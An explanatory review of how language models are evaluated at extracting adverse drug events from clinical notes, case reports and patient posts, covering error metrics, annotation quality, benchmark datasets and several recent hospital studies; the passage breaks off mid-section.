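# How well language models extract adverse drug events from clinical notes, case reports and social media

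## What the task is and how errors are counted

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm, mostly after they reach the market. Trials before approval often enrol no more than a few thousand people, so a harm that affects one patient in twenty thousand may go unnoticed until doctors have prescribed the drug widely. Staff at drug companies, hospitals and regulators read accounts of patients who fell ill after taking a medicine, enter what happened into a structured record and look for patterns across many records. In adverse drug event extraction, a program does this reading and returns the harmful events in each text, together with the drugs the writer held responsible.

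Recent programs of this kind mostly use language models, which learn the patterns of language from large amounts of text. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, found 83 studies from January 2022 to March 2026 that tested large language models on drug safety work. Most of these studies ran the models on old records or benchmark datasets, or aimed only to show that an idea could work, so there are far more published test scores than reports of daily use.

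What counts as a correct answer depends on which of three overlapping terms a test uses. An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence after a patient takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse drug event (ADE) is harm related to the use of a medicine, including harm from errors in its use, such as a tenfold overdose. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to a medicine that is at least reasonably suspected of causing it. If someone takes a blood pressure tablet and later breaks a wrist by slipping on an icy pavement, that is an adverse event but not an ADE. If the tablet made them faint and the fall broke the wrist, it is both. A model that reports both fractures is correct on a test for adverse events, but the first fracture counts as an error on a test for ADEs.

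### Why drug safety depends on free text

Regulators depend heavily on people choosing to report suspected reactions, and most reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of hospital practice, gives under-reporting rates as high as 94%, a figure from an earlier systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that compared voluntary reports with reactions found by monitoring schemes in hospitals and general practices. Even severe reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, and only 4% of 674 Canadian episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, however, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. There is no reliable overall figure. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* treats the extent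 of under-reporting as unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5% to 10% of reactions are reported.

Hospitals also give each visit a set of diagnosis codes, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Searching those codes would take much less work than reading the notes, but it misses most ADEs. *Evaluating adverse drug event reporting in administrative data from emergency departments* looked up the codes for 221 patients whom emergency staff had diagnosed with an ADE. Only 15 of them (6.8%) had a code that plainly named a drug as the cause. Including codes that made an ADE merely possible raised the count to 62 (28.1%).

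Codes do better when the event puts the patient in hospital. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that codes caught about 68% of hospitalised cases in which cancer drugs that release the immune system led it to attack healthy organs, so they still missed about a third. Adding more codes to the search is not an easy fix, because *Clinical coding of prospectively identified paediatric adverse drug reactions* found that hospital coders used a wide variety of codes for the same type of reaction. The doctor's note also usually names the drug, which a code for a cough does not.

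### Three kinds of text

Clinical notes are the entries that doctors, nurses and pharmacists write in a patient's record, such as progress notes and discharge summaries. They are long, repetitive and mostly about things other than adverse drug events (ADEs). Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* that these notes often mention an ADE only briefly.

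A case report informs a company or regulator of one patient's suspected reaction and includes a free-text narrative. Most of the case reports discussed here come from two American databases, FAERS for drugs and biologic products and VAERS for vaccines. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched AEMS, a single platform that replaces FAERS and displays the VAERS data. Before that, the agency handled about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, which also covered devices, food and tobacco. Researchers still use the old names, and the VAERS website and its reporting rules have not changed (Fiscus, 2026, *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). The number of reports may grow, because an American government plan from October 2026 includes payments to doctors who report suspected side effects of vaccines (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new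 plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

VAERS accepts reports from anyone, without any judgement about cause. The FDA warns that its own database contains duplicates and unverified details, and that the reports can't be used to work out how often an event occurs. The narrative therefore matters, because it may be the only place where a reader learns what else the patient was taking, or whether the symptom stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug.

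The third source is social media. Patients write these posts for each other, using slang and misspelling drug names, and some posts describe complaints that patients never report to a doctor.

### The steps, on one sentence

Take an invented line from a clinic note: "Stopped lisinopril because of a dry cough, started losartan." Both drugs lower blood pressure.

The first step is to decide whether the text describes an event, as it does here. If the doctor had written "warned about cough with lisinopril", the note would have mentioned the same drug and symptom without describing an event.

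Next the program marks the words. "Lisinopril" and "losartan" are drugs, and "dry cough" is the event. Researchers call this named entity recognition.

The program then links the event to a drug, a step known as relation extraction. The sentence contains two possible pairs, cough with lisinopril and cough with losartan, and only the first is correct. A human reader can tell from the words "because of", but a program that relies on how close the words are to each other could just as easily pick losartan. Kim and colleagues found that models are consistently better at identifying events than at attributing them to a cause.

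The next step is coding, in which staff or a program translates "dry cough" into a term from MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary that regulators require for coding adverse events. The report is then counted together with those of "nagging cough" and "tickly cough".

The last step is to judge severity and cause, and the sentence gives little information about either. The cough was bad enough for someone to change the treatment, but the doctor did not record whether it kept the patient awake or went away afterwards. The doctor clearly blamed lisinopril, but that does not establish that lisinopril caused the cough. Formal schemes exist for judging whether a drug caused an event, and Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, tested models on one of them with FAERS cases. Extracting what the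 writer believed is a separate task from assessing whether the writer was right, and a good score on one is no evidence of ability at the other.

### Encoder models and generative models

An encoder model, such as BERT, is a smaller language model that developers train on labelled examples to tag words or classify text. In the lisinopril sentence, it labels each word as drug, event or neither. It can mislabel a word, but it cannot add words that are not in the sentence.

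A generative model, such as GPT, writes its answer in response to a prompt. One model can therefore do every step above, but its answer can also contain an event that is not in the text.

The models also differ in how people prepare them. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the model an instruction but no examples. In *irAE-GPT*, Bejan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method with three GPT models, asking them to answer yes if the cancer drugs had caused a given condition in the patient described in each note, and no otherwise. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the instruction. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled texts, which changes its weights. Encoder models generally need fine-tuning, and generative models can also be fine-tuned.

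Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning on texts from the field generally improves performance but makes it less certain that the model will work elsewhere. Prompting needs few labelled examples, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Bejan and colleagues listed synonyms for some conditions in their prompt, and their models failed to connect "liver inflammation" with hepatitis because that phrase was missing from the list.

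### Counting errors

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, meaning labels that people have assigned to the same texts. Suppose there are 1,000 notes and 100 of them contain an ADE. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 produces this:

| | Event in the note | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
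| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real events that the model finds, here 80 of 100. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 20%, and equals one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of event-free notes that the model leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900. Precision is the share of flagged notes that contain an event. The model flagged 125 notes, and 80 of them contained an event, so precision is 64%.

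F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

This model's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and sensitivity, is 0.71. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a good score by flagging everything. Flagging all 1,000 notes would give perfect sensitivity but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18.

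Even with a specificity of 0.95, more than a third of the flags are wrong because event-free notes are so much more common. If only 10 of the 1,000 notes contained an event, the same model would find 8 and raise about 50 false alarms, and precision would drop to 14%. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review of cancer studies, includes a real example, a prospective comparison in which sensitivity was about 95%, specificity about 94% and precision only about 15%. At that sensitivity and specificity, precision would be about 15% if roughly one hospital encounter in ninety involved an event.

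Strict matching requires the model to mark exactly the same words as the human, while relaxed matching requires only an overlap. If the human marked "dry cough" and the model marked "cough", relaxed matching counts a success, but strict matching counts two errors, one missed event and one false one. In *AE-GPT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to find events in VAERS reports scored an F1 of 0.704 under strict matching and 0.816 under relaxed matching on the same output. The relaxed score is often more relevant to drug safety because a reviewer loses little by seeing "cough" instead of "dry cough", though this is less true when the model drops a word like "fatal".

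### Why scores from different studies do not line up

An F1 of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. According to *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, 76.7% of the test notes in the 2018 n2c2 research competition, which used discharge summaries, contain an ADE, but only 5.7% of the drug mentions are tied to one. A program that flagged every note would score an F1 of 0.87, while one that flagged every drug mention would score 0.11.

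Error rates change again when they are counted per patient instead of per note, because they then depend on how many flagged notes it takes to flag a patient. Bejan and colleagues had an average of 264 notes per patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and 7 at their second hospital. If a model wrongly flags 5% of event-free notes and its errors are independent, practically every patient with 264 notes will get at least one false flag, compared with about 30% of patients with 7 notes.

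At Vanderbilt, the researchers looked for the number of flagged notes needed to count a patient as having the event that gave the best F1, which was 6, 10 or 18 depending on the model. Sensitivity per patient was 0.57, so 43% of the events were missed. In a note-by-note test on 20 patients from the same hospital, sensitivity was 0.75 to 0.81. At the two other sites, a single flagged note was enough, and sensitivity per patient was 0.86 and 0.92. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. Much of the spread probably comes from the counting rule, although the patients and notes also differed.

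When a model extracts many types of event, a micro-average pools all the decisions before computing F1, while a macro-average is the mean of the scores for each type, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, a review of earlier systems, warns that two formulas for macro-averaged F1 are in use, that their results can differ by as much as 0.5, and that papers seldom state which one they used.

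Some studies also average F1 over the two possible answers, "event" and "no event". Gallifant and colleagues do this for their detection score of 0.92, according to a footnote to their results. In the 1,000-note example, F1 is 0.71 for "event" and 0.96 for "no event", which is higher because most notes are easy. Averaging the two gives the same model a score of 0.84.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

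False alarms take time to review. In the trial by Gallifant and colleagues, research staff working without AI took a median of 428 seconds to review a note. At that pace, reviewing the 45 false alarms in the example would take a little over five hours. This is probably an overestimate, because the staff were also grading severity and cause for six conditions, and a reader can dismiss an obvious mistake faster. If nobody checks the flags, false events enter the safety database and distort the counts.

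When a model misses an adverse event, nobody opens the note, so the event goes unnoticed. The patient may get the same drug again, and a pattern that would have shown up after five reports has only four. Companies also have a legal duty to report adverse events. In March 2026 the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, over possible unreported side effects, and PharmTech (2026) reports that the agency cited three deaths, one of them a suicide. That case does not involve a language model, but it shows that regulators take missing reports seriously.

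F1 gives missed events and false alarms equal weight. Suppose another model finds 64 of the 100 events, misses 36 and raises only 16 false alarms. Its precision is 80% and its sensitivity 64%, the reverse of the model above, so its F1 is also 0.71. The first model finds 16 more real events but raises 29 more false alarms. At 428 seconds each, those extra false alarms take about three and a half hours to read, or 13 minutes for every additional event found. That may not be worthwhile for a mild cough with a drug already well known to cause coughs, but it is well worthwhile for liver failure with a new drug.

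Developers can often trade missed events for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the cut-off at which a model flags a note. Choosing the cut-off well requires judging how serious each kind of error is. It also requires calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence.

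## The human labels that models are scored against

The 1,000-note example assumed that someone knew which 100 notes contained an event. In a real evaluation, annotators read the texts and mark the events, and they miss some. The scoring program counts an event they missed as a false alarm if the model finds it, and ignores the event if the model misses it too. A published sensitivity is therefore the share of labelled events that the model found, which equals the share of real events only when the labels are complete.

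### How people build a reference standard

Researchers start with written guidelines, which tell annotators what to mark and how many words of each phrase to include. If the guidelines leave out a kind of event, models lose no marks for missing it. *Evaluating knowledge fusion models on detecting adverse drug events in text* (Wegner, Fröhlich and Madan, 2025) describes PsyTAR, a set of 891 patient reviews of four antidepressants that labels ADEs and withdrawal symptoms separately. Withdrawal symptoms are harms from using a medicine, but a model that reports them as ADEs will lose marks on PsyTAR.

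Two people then label the same texts separately and settle their differences through discussion or a third person, a step called adjudication. *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events* describes this process for 1,394 notes from 47 cancer patients at Ohio State University. A resident physician and a biologist each read every note, and a third annotator reviewed their disagreements.

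Adjudicators usually see only the disagreements, so they don't catch events that both annotators missed. If each annotator misses 10 events in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same event about once in 100. But misses tend to coincide, because both annotators are likely to skim the same repetitive medication list. If half of their misses overlap, the reference standard will lack five events in 100.

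Having two people label every document from scratch is expensive, so many teams take shortcuts. For MADE, a set of hospital notes from cancer patients, a second annotator edited the first annotator's labels. This kept costs down, according to *Overview of the First Natural Language Processing Challenge* (Jagannatha, Liu and colleagues, 2019), but the second annotator was probably less likely to notice anything the first had missed.

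### What agreement statistics can and can't show

Suppose two annotators read 1,000 notes and each flags 100. They both flag 80 of the same notes, each flags 20 that the other does not, and they both leave 880 blank. They agree on 96% of the notes, but most of that is easy agreement about notes with nothing in them. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each flagged notes at random at their usual rate:

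κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In this example it also comes to 0.78. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, handles missing labels and can give larger disagreements more weight, so that "mild" against "fatal" counts more than "mild" against "moderate".

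Neither statistic works very well when annotators mark phrases in text, because there is no natural way to count the phrases that both rightly left unmarked. Researchers therefore often treat one annotator's labels as the reference and compute the other's F1 against them.

None of these numbers measures how many events both annotators missed. If 10 of the 880 notes they both left blank did contain an event, kappa would still be 0.78. If adjudication then leaves 100 notes labelled as events and a model finds 80 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%. But 110 notes actually contain events, so its true sensitivity is between 73% and 82%, depending on how many of the other 10 it flagged.

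Agreement figures also depend on how researchers obtain them. The MADE annotators had not worked independently, so Jagannatha and colleagues separately had five people label the same three documents. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.628 for marking the words and 0.424 for marking and linking them. *Clinical Relation Extraction Toward Drug Safety Surveillance Using Electronic Health Record Narratives* reports a kappa of 0.93 for 791 notes, also from cancer patients and with similar labels. Three documents are too few to show which figure is closer to the true level of agreement.

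### The main public test sets

| Test set | Texts | Number | What the annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 2018 | Discharge summaries from an intensive care database | 505 | Drugs, ADEs, reasons for prescribing and six details such as dose |
| MADE 1.0 | Hospital notes of 21 cancer patients | 1,089 | Drugs and their details, ADEs, indications, severity, other symptoms |
| CADEC | Posts on the drug review site AskaPatient | 1,253 | ADEs, drugs, diseases, symptoms, other findings |
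| SMM4H 2021, extraction task | Tweets | 1,300 | ADEs only |
| ADE corpus | Published case reports | 2,972 | Drugs, ADEs, dosages |

The organisers of n2c2, a series of competitions on clinical text, had four physician assistant students and three nurses label the summaries. *An ensemble of neural models for nested adverse drug events* lists the nine labels, which separate ADEs from the reasons for giving a drug. For example, a model has to distinguish a rash being treated with a steroid from one caused by an antibiotic.

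MADE is stricter and requires the note to contain words that tie the harm to the drug. Only 1,940 phrases met this condition, while annotators labeled 39,384 as other signs, symptoms and diseases. The drug and the event can be far apart in the note, in one case by 3,662 characters. The notes come from only 21 patients, one of whom accounts for 166 of them, so they cover a narrow range of illnesses and probably of writing habits.

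CADEC dates from 2015 and contains posts about 12 drugs, written between 2001 and 2013 and labeled by four annotators. Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H) is a series of competitions whose data change from one edition to the next. Its 2021 extraction set has no drug labels, so it can't test whether a model links an adverse event to the right drug.

Each of these datasets contains only one kind of text. Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2024) built the *MultiADE* benchmark to cover several kinds because they found that most, if not all, earlier datasets and competitions covered only one. Researchers can use it to train a model on one source and test it on another, which is closer to what happens when a drug company buys a tool developed on someone else's records.

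### Test texts that models may already have read

Generative models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, and a model may have memorized the answers to a test set that was in its training data. CADEC and the ADE corpus, which dates from 2012, are both old enough to have been included. The earlier SMM4H sets could have been included too, since *Data and systems for medication-related text classification and concept normalization from Twitter* (2018) lists the public release of labelled tweets as one of the aims of the 2017 competition. MADE has been available since its 2018 competition. The n2c2 summaries are just as old, but researchers must sign an agreement to get them, so they are less likely to have been included in a web crawl.

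Researchers still test new models on the older labeled datasets. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, tests whether they can tell if a sentence from the ADE corpus mentions an adverse drug effect.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether current models have memorised these sets. Researchers could easily check by giving a model the first half of a CADEC post and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word, or by comparing its scores on old posts with its scores on posts written after its training ended. The nine recurring limitations that Kim and colleagues list in their review do not include test-set exposure.

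### Discharge summaries from Edinburgh

Private records avoid this problem. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) labels 2,040 summaries from 200 patients aged 70 or over in the Edinburgh area. Researchers can use the summaries only inside a secure computing environment. The team chose 14 events with help from clinicians and a workshop for older people: falls, delirium, pressure injuries, four kinds of fracture, three kinds of bleeding, chest and urinary infections, constipation and seizures. The annotators did not label drugs, so the dataset can test whether a model finds adverse events but not whether it links them to drugs.

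Many sets simply ignore an event that the doctor denies or doubts. Here the annotators mark it and attach attributes:

- Negation covers events that did not happen, such as a scan that finds no bleeding in the skull.
- "Suspected" records the doctor's doubt, while "low confidence" records the annotator's. If a husband says that his wife broke her leg, the annotator marks a hip fracture with low confidence, because it may have been another part of the leg.
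- "History of" covers past events, including old drug reactions in the allergy list, and "referral" covers events that another specialist is to investigate.
- "Implicit mention" is a slightly misleading name. It covers events that the letter mentions but the patient did not have, such as constipation when the doctor prescribed laxatives to prevent it.
- A further attribute marks events that began in hospital.

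Annotators label events that the doctor describes without naming in the same way as named events. For example, if a patient arrives confused and agitated and settles after treatment, the annotator marks delirium even if the word never appears.

A junior doctor and a geriatrician both labelled a pilot set of 50 summaries, discussed their differences and added examples to the guidelines. They then both labelled the 409 test summaries, and the junior doctor alone labelled the remaining 1,581 for training. The table gives their agreement on the test summaries as F1, next to the F1 of the best model for each task.

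| Label | Annotators, per summary | Best model, per summary | Annotators, per mention | Best model, per mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event only | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.781 | 0.874 |
| Event and negation | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Event and all attributes | 0.829 | 0.730 | 0.701 | 0.675 |

Cohen's kappa per summary was 0.927 for the event alone and 0.826 with all attributes. The score of 0.943 is less impressive than it looks because the event-only labels omit negation, so a model gets credit for reporting a fall in a patient who did not fall. With all attributes, the best model per summary missed about a quarter of the labels.

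Per mention, the best models agreed with the reference more than the two doctors agreed with each other, except when all the attributes counted. The models may have exceeded the doctors' agreement on the simpler labels because they learned the junior doctor's habits from that doctor's labels, though the two figures may also use different matching rules.

The models did poorly with negated delirium and with events that began in hospital when tested on invented example letters. The data contain only six seizures and nine cases of constipation that began in hospital, which is a limitation because patients often start new drugs there. All the models were older types, mostly BERT and its medical variants. The privacy rules that keep the letters off the web also kept GPT-4 out of the secure environment, so large generative models had not yet been tested on the dataset.

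### Samples with too many events

Test sets usually contain far more ADEs than ordinary text. More than three quarters of the n2c2 summaries contain one. *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models* also reports on labelled notes from Vanderbilt's own hospital, where 12.2% of the training notes and 8.3% of the test notes contained an ADE. Even those figures are high for hospital notes in general, because the study kept only notes that mentioned one of two antidepressants, from children already known to have had ADEs related to those drugs.

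Patient posts show a similar gap. CADEC's posts come from a site that collects experiences with drugs, and 1,107 of the 1,253 (88%) contain an ADE. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes a program that found a drug paired with an ADE in 6.02% of about 2.1 million posts from French forums. The program's mistakes affect that figure, but the true share is unlikely to be near 88%.

The model from the 1,000-note example would have a precision of 98% on the n2c2 summaries and 59% on the Vanderbilt test notes. The Vanderbilt team trained and tested models on both sets. Their best area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, was 0.840 on n2c2 and 0.536 on the Vanderbilt notes. Part of that drop occurs because this measure falls as events become rarer, and part may come from the notes themselves.

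Enriching a sample reduces the number of notes annotators have to read. When 8.3% of notes contain an event, they have to read about 1,200 to find 100 that do. About 36 of the 432 notes in the Vanderbilt test set contain an ADE, so each missed note lowers sensitivity by nearly three percentage points. An enriched sample can give a steadier estimate of sensitivity if its events resemble those in ordinary notes, but precision measured on it does not apply to ordinary notes, where events are rarer.

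### Events that nobody wrote down

Lisinopril can raise potassium. If a patient's potassium rises a week after they start the drug, and the notes record both facts without connecting them, annotators following MADE's rules label the high potassium as an ordinary sign, not an adverse drug event. A model that infers the connection is marked wrong, while one that looks only for phrases like "because of" is not penalized.

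Other teams allow more inference. The Vanderbilt annotators counted a note as positive if the doctor had changed the dose because of an ADE without stating the reason, or planned to change it if a symptom got worse. Reviewers who also have laboratory results and prescribing records can label reactions that the treating doctor never recognised. A model that reads only the notes will miss some of these events because the notes don't contain them.

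The false negative rate depends heavily on whether unrecognised reactions are counted. If doctors recognise and record half of the reactions their patients have, a model that finds 90% of the recorded reactions and none of the others misses 10% of recorded reactions but 55% of all reactions. The unrecognised reactions may be more valuable for drug safety, because a doctor who has not noticed a reaction will not report it.

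### How good the evaluations are

In their August 2026 review, Kim and colleagues rated the 83 studies on seven aspects of quality. Two raters independently answered 15 questions about each study, and a single "no" put the relevant aspect at high risk. One rater judged 58 studies to be high-risk on evaluation design, and the other judged 63. On external validity, meaning whether the results are likely to hold elsewhere, the high-risk counts were 42 and 45. The studies did much better on reporting their outcomes, where the raters judged 69 and 70 to be low-risk.

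The raters agreed on 525 of 581 judgements, with a kappa of 0.837, so the ratings do not depend much on who made them. The checklist also affects the ratings. Kim and colleagues adapted it from several existing tools, and nobody has validated it independently. A high-risk rating means that a study's result could be wrong because of its design, not that it is wrong.

Kim and colleagues did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in design, data, task and outcome. Averaging an F1 for finding drug names in tweets with an F1 for flagging hospital notes would not measure performance on either task. Many studies also gave no confidence intervals, which a standard meta-analysis needs to weight each result. The reviewers therefore describe the results separately and do not treat a higher score in one study as proof that its model is better.

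## Finding events in clinical notes

Clinical notes are the largest group in the review by Kim and colleagues, with 26 of its 83 studies. The main recent evaluations come from cancer centres, family doctors, intensive care and general hospital wards. Some of them report only F1, which is not enough to work out what share of events the model missed; that requires sensitivity, which the others report.

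### Six side effects of immunotherapy

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that lift restraints on the immune system. Gallifant and colleagues report that these drugs cause immune reactions in up to 40% of patients, while Bejan and colleagues report 74% to 90%, depending on the treatment. The difference probably comes from whether mild reactions are counted.

Gallifant and colleagues built a system in Boston that reads one note at a time and looks for inflammation of the lungs (pneumonitis), liver (hepatitis), bowel (colitis), heart muscle (myocarditis), thyroid (thyroiditis) and skin (dermatitis). They call it agentic, which here means that it splits the job into small steps and sends each one to a language model with separate instructions. Each condition goes through four steps:

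1. Detection. The model decides whether the note describes the condition, as a current problem or a past one. It does this three times independently, and a further call to the model, the "judge", settles any disagreement.
2. Grading. The model rates severity on the US National Cancer Institute's scale, on which 1 is mild and 5 is death. This step also uses three runs.
3. Attribution. In a single run, the model records whether the doctor blamed the cancer drug.
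4. Certainty. Another single run records how sure the doctor seemed, from "unlikely" to "definite".

The last two steps capture what the doctor wrote, whether or not the doctor was right.

The researchers labelled 289 notes written between 2015 and 2024. They adjusted their prompts on 26 of these, all from patients with pneumonitis, and tested on the other 263. They did not tune the prompts for the other five conditions, which makes the scores for those conditions more believable. GPT-4.1-mini performed best and cost about two cents a note. The team chose models that were either cheap or small enough to run on hospital hardware, so we can infer little from the results about the strongest models of 2026.

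Detection F1 was 0.92 for current events and 0.91 for past ones. Using a single run instead of three runs and a judge cost about half as much but lowered the F1 for current events to 0.78. This gap suggests that many single-run errors were random, because a model that always misread a certain phrase would have made the same mistake in all three runs.

The team also tried a list of 779 search terms without a language model. The list detected events as well as or better than some of the language models. Doctors at a cancer centre usually know what these drugs do and write "pneumonitis" when they suspect it, so a word search can find many events. It can't grade an event's severity or show whether the doctor blamed the drug.

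### Why the miss rate is hard to see

The detection score of 0.92 is an average over both answers, "event" and "no event". The article reports sensitivity in an extended-data figure, not in its main tables.

The F1 of 0.87 for colitis doesn't show how many cases were missed, because F1 averages precision and recall. If 20 of the 263 test notes described current colitis, a system that missed 3 of them (15%) and raised 2 false alarms would score 0.87, and so would one that missed none but raised 6 false alarms.

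### Grading severity

Grading was much harder than detection, with an F1 of 0.66 for current events. F1 was highest for skin and thyroid reactions (0.73 and 0.72) and lowest for colitis (0.51). Most mistakes involved grades 2 and 3.

Even the hepatitis score of 0.66 may overstate the system's performance. It is the average F1 across six grades, from 0 (no event) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers set F1 to 1.0 for any grade that had no examples. If the test notes included no fatal hepatitis, the average for the other five grades was 0.59. If they also included no grade 4 hepatitis, the average for the remaining four was 0.49.

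Grading is difficult partly because of what the notes leave out or leave unclear. The grade for colitis depends on how many extra stools the patient passes each day, and doctors often don't write the number down. Gallifant and colleagues also give an example where the facts are recorded but need interpretation. A patient who takes thyroid hormone for an underactive thyroid has a grade 2 reaction. If that patient is in hospital, the grade rises to 3 only when the thyroid problem caused or prolonged the stay, and the note may not make that clear. The system did better when it only had to separate grade 3 and above from the rest, which is often enough for deciding which cases to look at first.

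### The fall on new notes

From May to July 2025 the researchers ran the system on 884 new notes as doctors wrote them, without letting it affect care. F1 fell to 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

These two figures pool three yes-or-no questions, so they are not detection scores: whether there was an event, whether the doctor blamed the drug, and whether the doctor expressed any certainty. On the older notes, each of the three had scored 0.92 or 0.93 for current events, so pooling them does not explain the fall. Gallifant and colleagues do not say whether the scores on the new notes also average the two answers, so a change of formula might explain some of the fall. In the 1,000-note example, the choice of formula alone changed the same model's score from 0.84 to 0.71.

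The system's severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 549 of the 884 notes (62%). Its answers on attribution matched in 87% and on certainty in 83%. A research assistant and an oncologist both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely about whether an event was present (kappa 0.91). The assistant labelled the rest alone, so some of the disagreements with the system may be the assistant's mistakes.

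### An earlier comparison with diagnosis codes

In 2024, Sun and colleagues, from the same hospital group, compared a language model with diagnosis codes. The 68% sensitivity for codes comes from their study. Mass General Brigham announced the result in *AI Tool Offers More Accurate Detection of Immune-Related Adverse Events*. The study appears to be the prospective comparison in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* that had a precision of only about 15%.

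If so, the model missed about 5% of the reactions, compared with about 32% for the codes. But the model also raised nearly six false flags for every correct one.

### The same drugs at other hospitals

Bejan and colleagues tested three GPT models on dozens of immune reactions instead of six. Of their 442 patients, 100 came from Vanderbilt, 70 from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and 272 from seven trials sponsored by the drug company Roche, according to Vanderbilt Health's *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026).

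The counting rule explains part of the gap in miss rates between Vanderbilt (43%) and the other two sources (14% and 8%), but the texts also differed:

- At Vanderbilt, the models read every note from the first dose until six months after the last one. The patients had reactions of any severity, in or out of hospital.
- At UCSF, every patient had been admitted to hospital, definitely or probably because of an immune reaction. The models read only the admission notes, specialist consultations and discharge summaries, in which doctors describe such a reaction at length.
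- In the trials, the models read narratives that physicians and scientists at the sponsor had already written up in standard terms.

The models missed the most events in Vanderbilt's notes, which are the closest to what a hospital would search for routine monitoring. Some of those misses may not be model errors, because Vanderbilt's experts labelled each patient from the whole health record. An event could therefore count as missed even if no note described it.

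Precision was only moderate, and the models had the most trouble identifying the cause of an event. For example, if a patient has diarrhoea from an infection while taking one of these drugs, a model that flags the diarrhoea as a drug reaction has found a real event but linked it to the wrong cause. F1 was 0.81 to 0.85 for gut reactions and 1.0 for blood disorders. Blood disorders were not among the four most common reactions, so their perfect score probably rests on few patients.

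### Notes from family doctors

Cancer doctors expect and look for these reactions, while family doctors see a wider range of drugs and write shorter notes. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz and colleagues (2026) studied 1,085 primary care notes from Manitoba, Canada.

The researchers used pharmacy records to choose notes likely to contain an adverse drug event (ADE). They looked for patients aged 55 or over who started a new drug within 30 days of collecting another drug of the same class, and who never went back to the old one. They took the last note before the switch. About a third of the notes (355) contained an ADE. The sample therefore covers harms bad enough to prompt a change of drug, and has few of the side effects that patients put up with or that doctors handle by lowering the dose.

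Two pharmacy students read the notes together and marked harms whether or not the doctor had suspected the drug. Because they worked together, there is no agreement statistic.

The team tested nine combinations of model and note format on 217 notes, 71 of which had an ADE. BioBERT, an encoder model trained on biomedical articles, had the highest sensitivity (76%), with a precision of 64%. The 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity is wide, from 63% to 90%, because only 71 notes had an ADE. The combination with the best F1 (0.73) had a sensitivity of 74% and a precision of 72%.

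A generative model called FollowIR, which had no training on these notes, also found 76% of the events, about as many as the best trained model. Its precision was 52%, so it raised more false alarms. It is built on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. All the models had to run inside a secure environment with no outside connection, which ruled out the commercial models of the time.

Katz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary notes contain an ADE. They calculated that in 100,000 such notes, their best-balanced model would flag about 74 real ADEs and 14,300 false positives, a precision of 0.5%. Even at one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 240 hours to find those 74.

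### Every kind of hospital note

The 0.1% figure is very uncertain. In *A Large Language Model for Extracting Post-marketing Adverse Drug Events*, Ludwig, Wang and colleagues (2026) expected about one ADE for every 10 hospital notes, a rate a hundred times higher. If one in 10 family doctors' notes contained an ADE, the Manitoba model's precision would be about 37%. The two teams count different events. Ludwig and colleagues include old reactions from the allergy list and any event that a drug could reasonably have caused.

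They wanted a tool that works on any note written by a doctor or pharmacist. They divided UCSF's notes into 31 kinds by specialty, inpatient or outpatient care, and whether the note described a procedure. They drew 12 notes of each kind, 372 in all, with no more than one per patient. They used OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before it answers.

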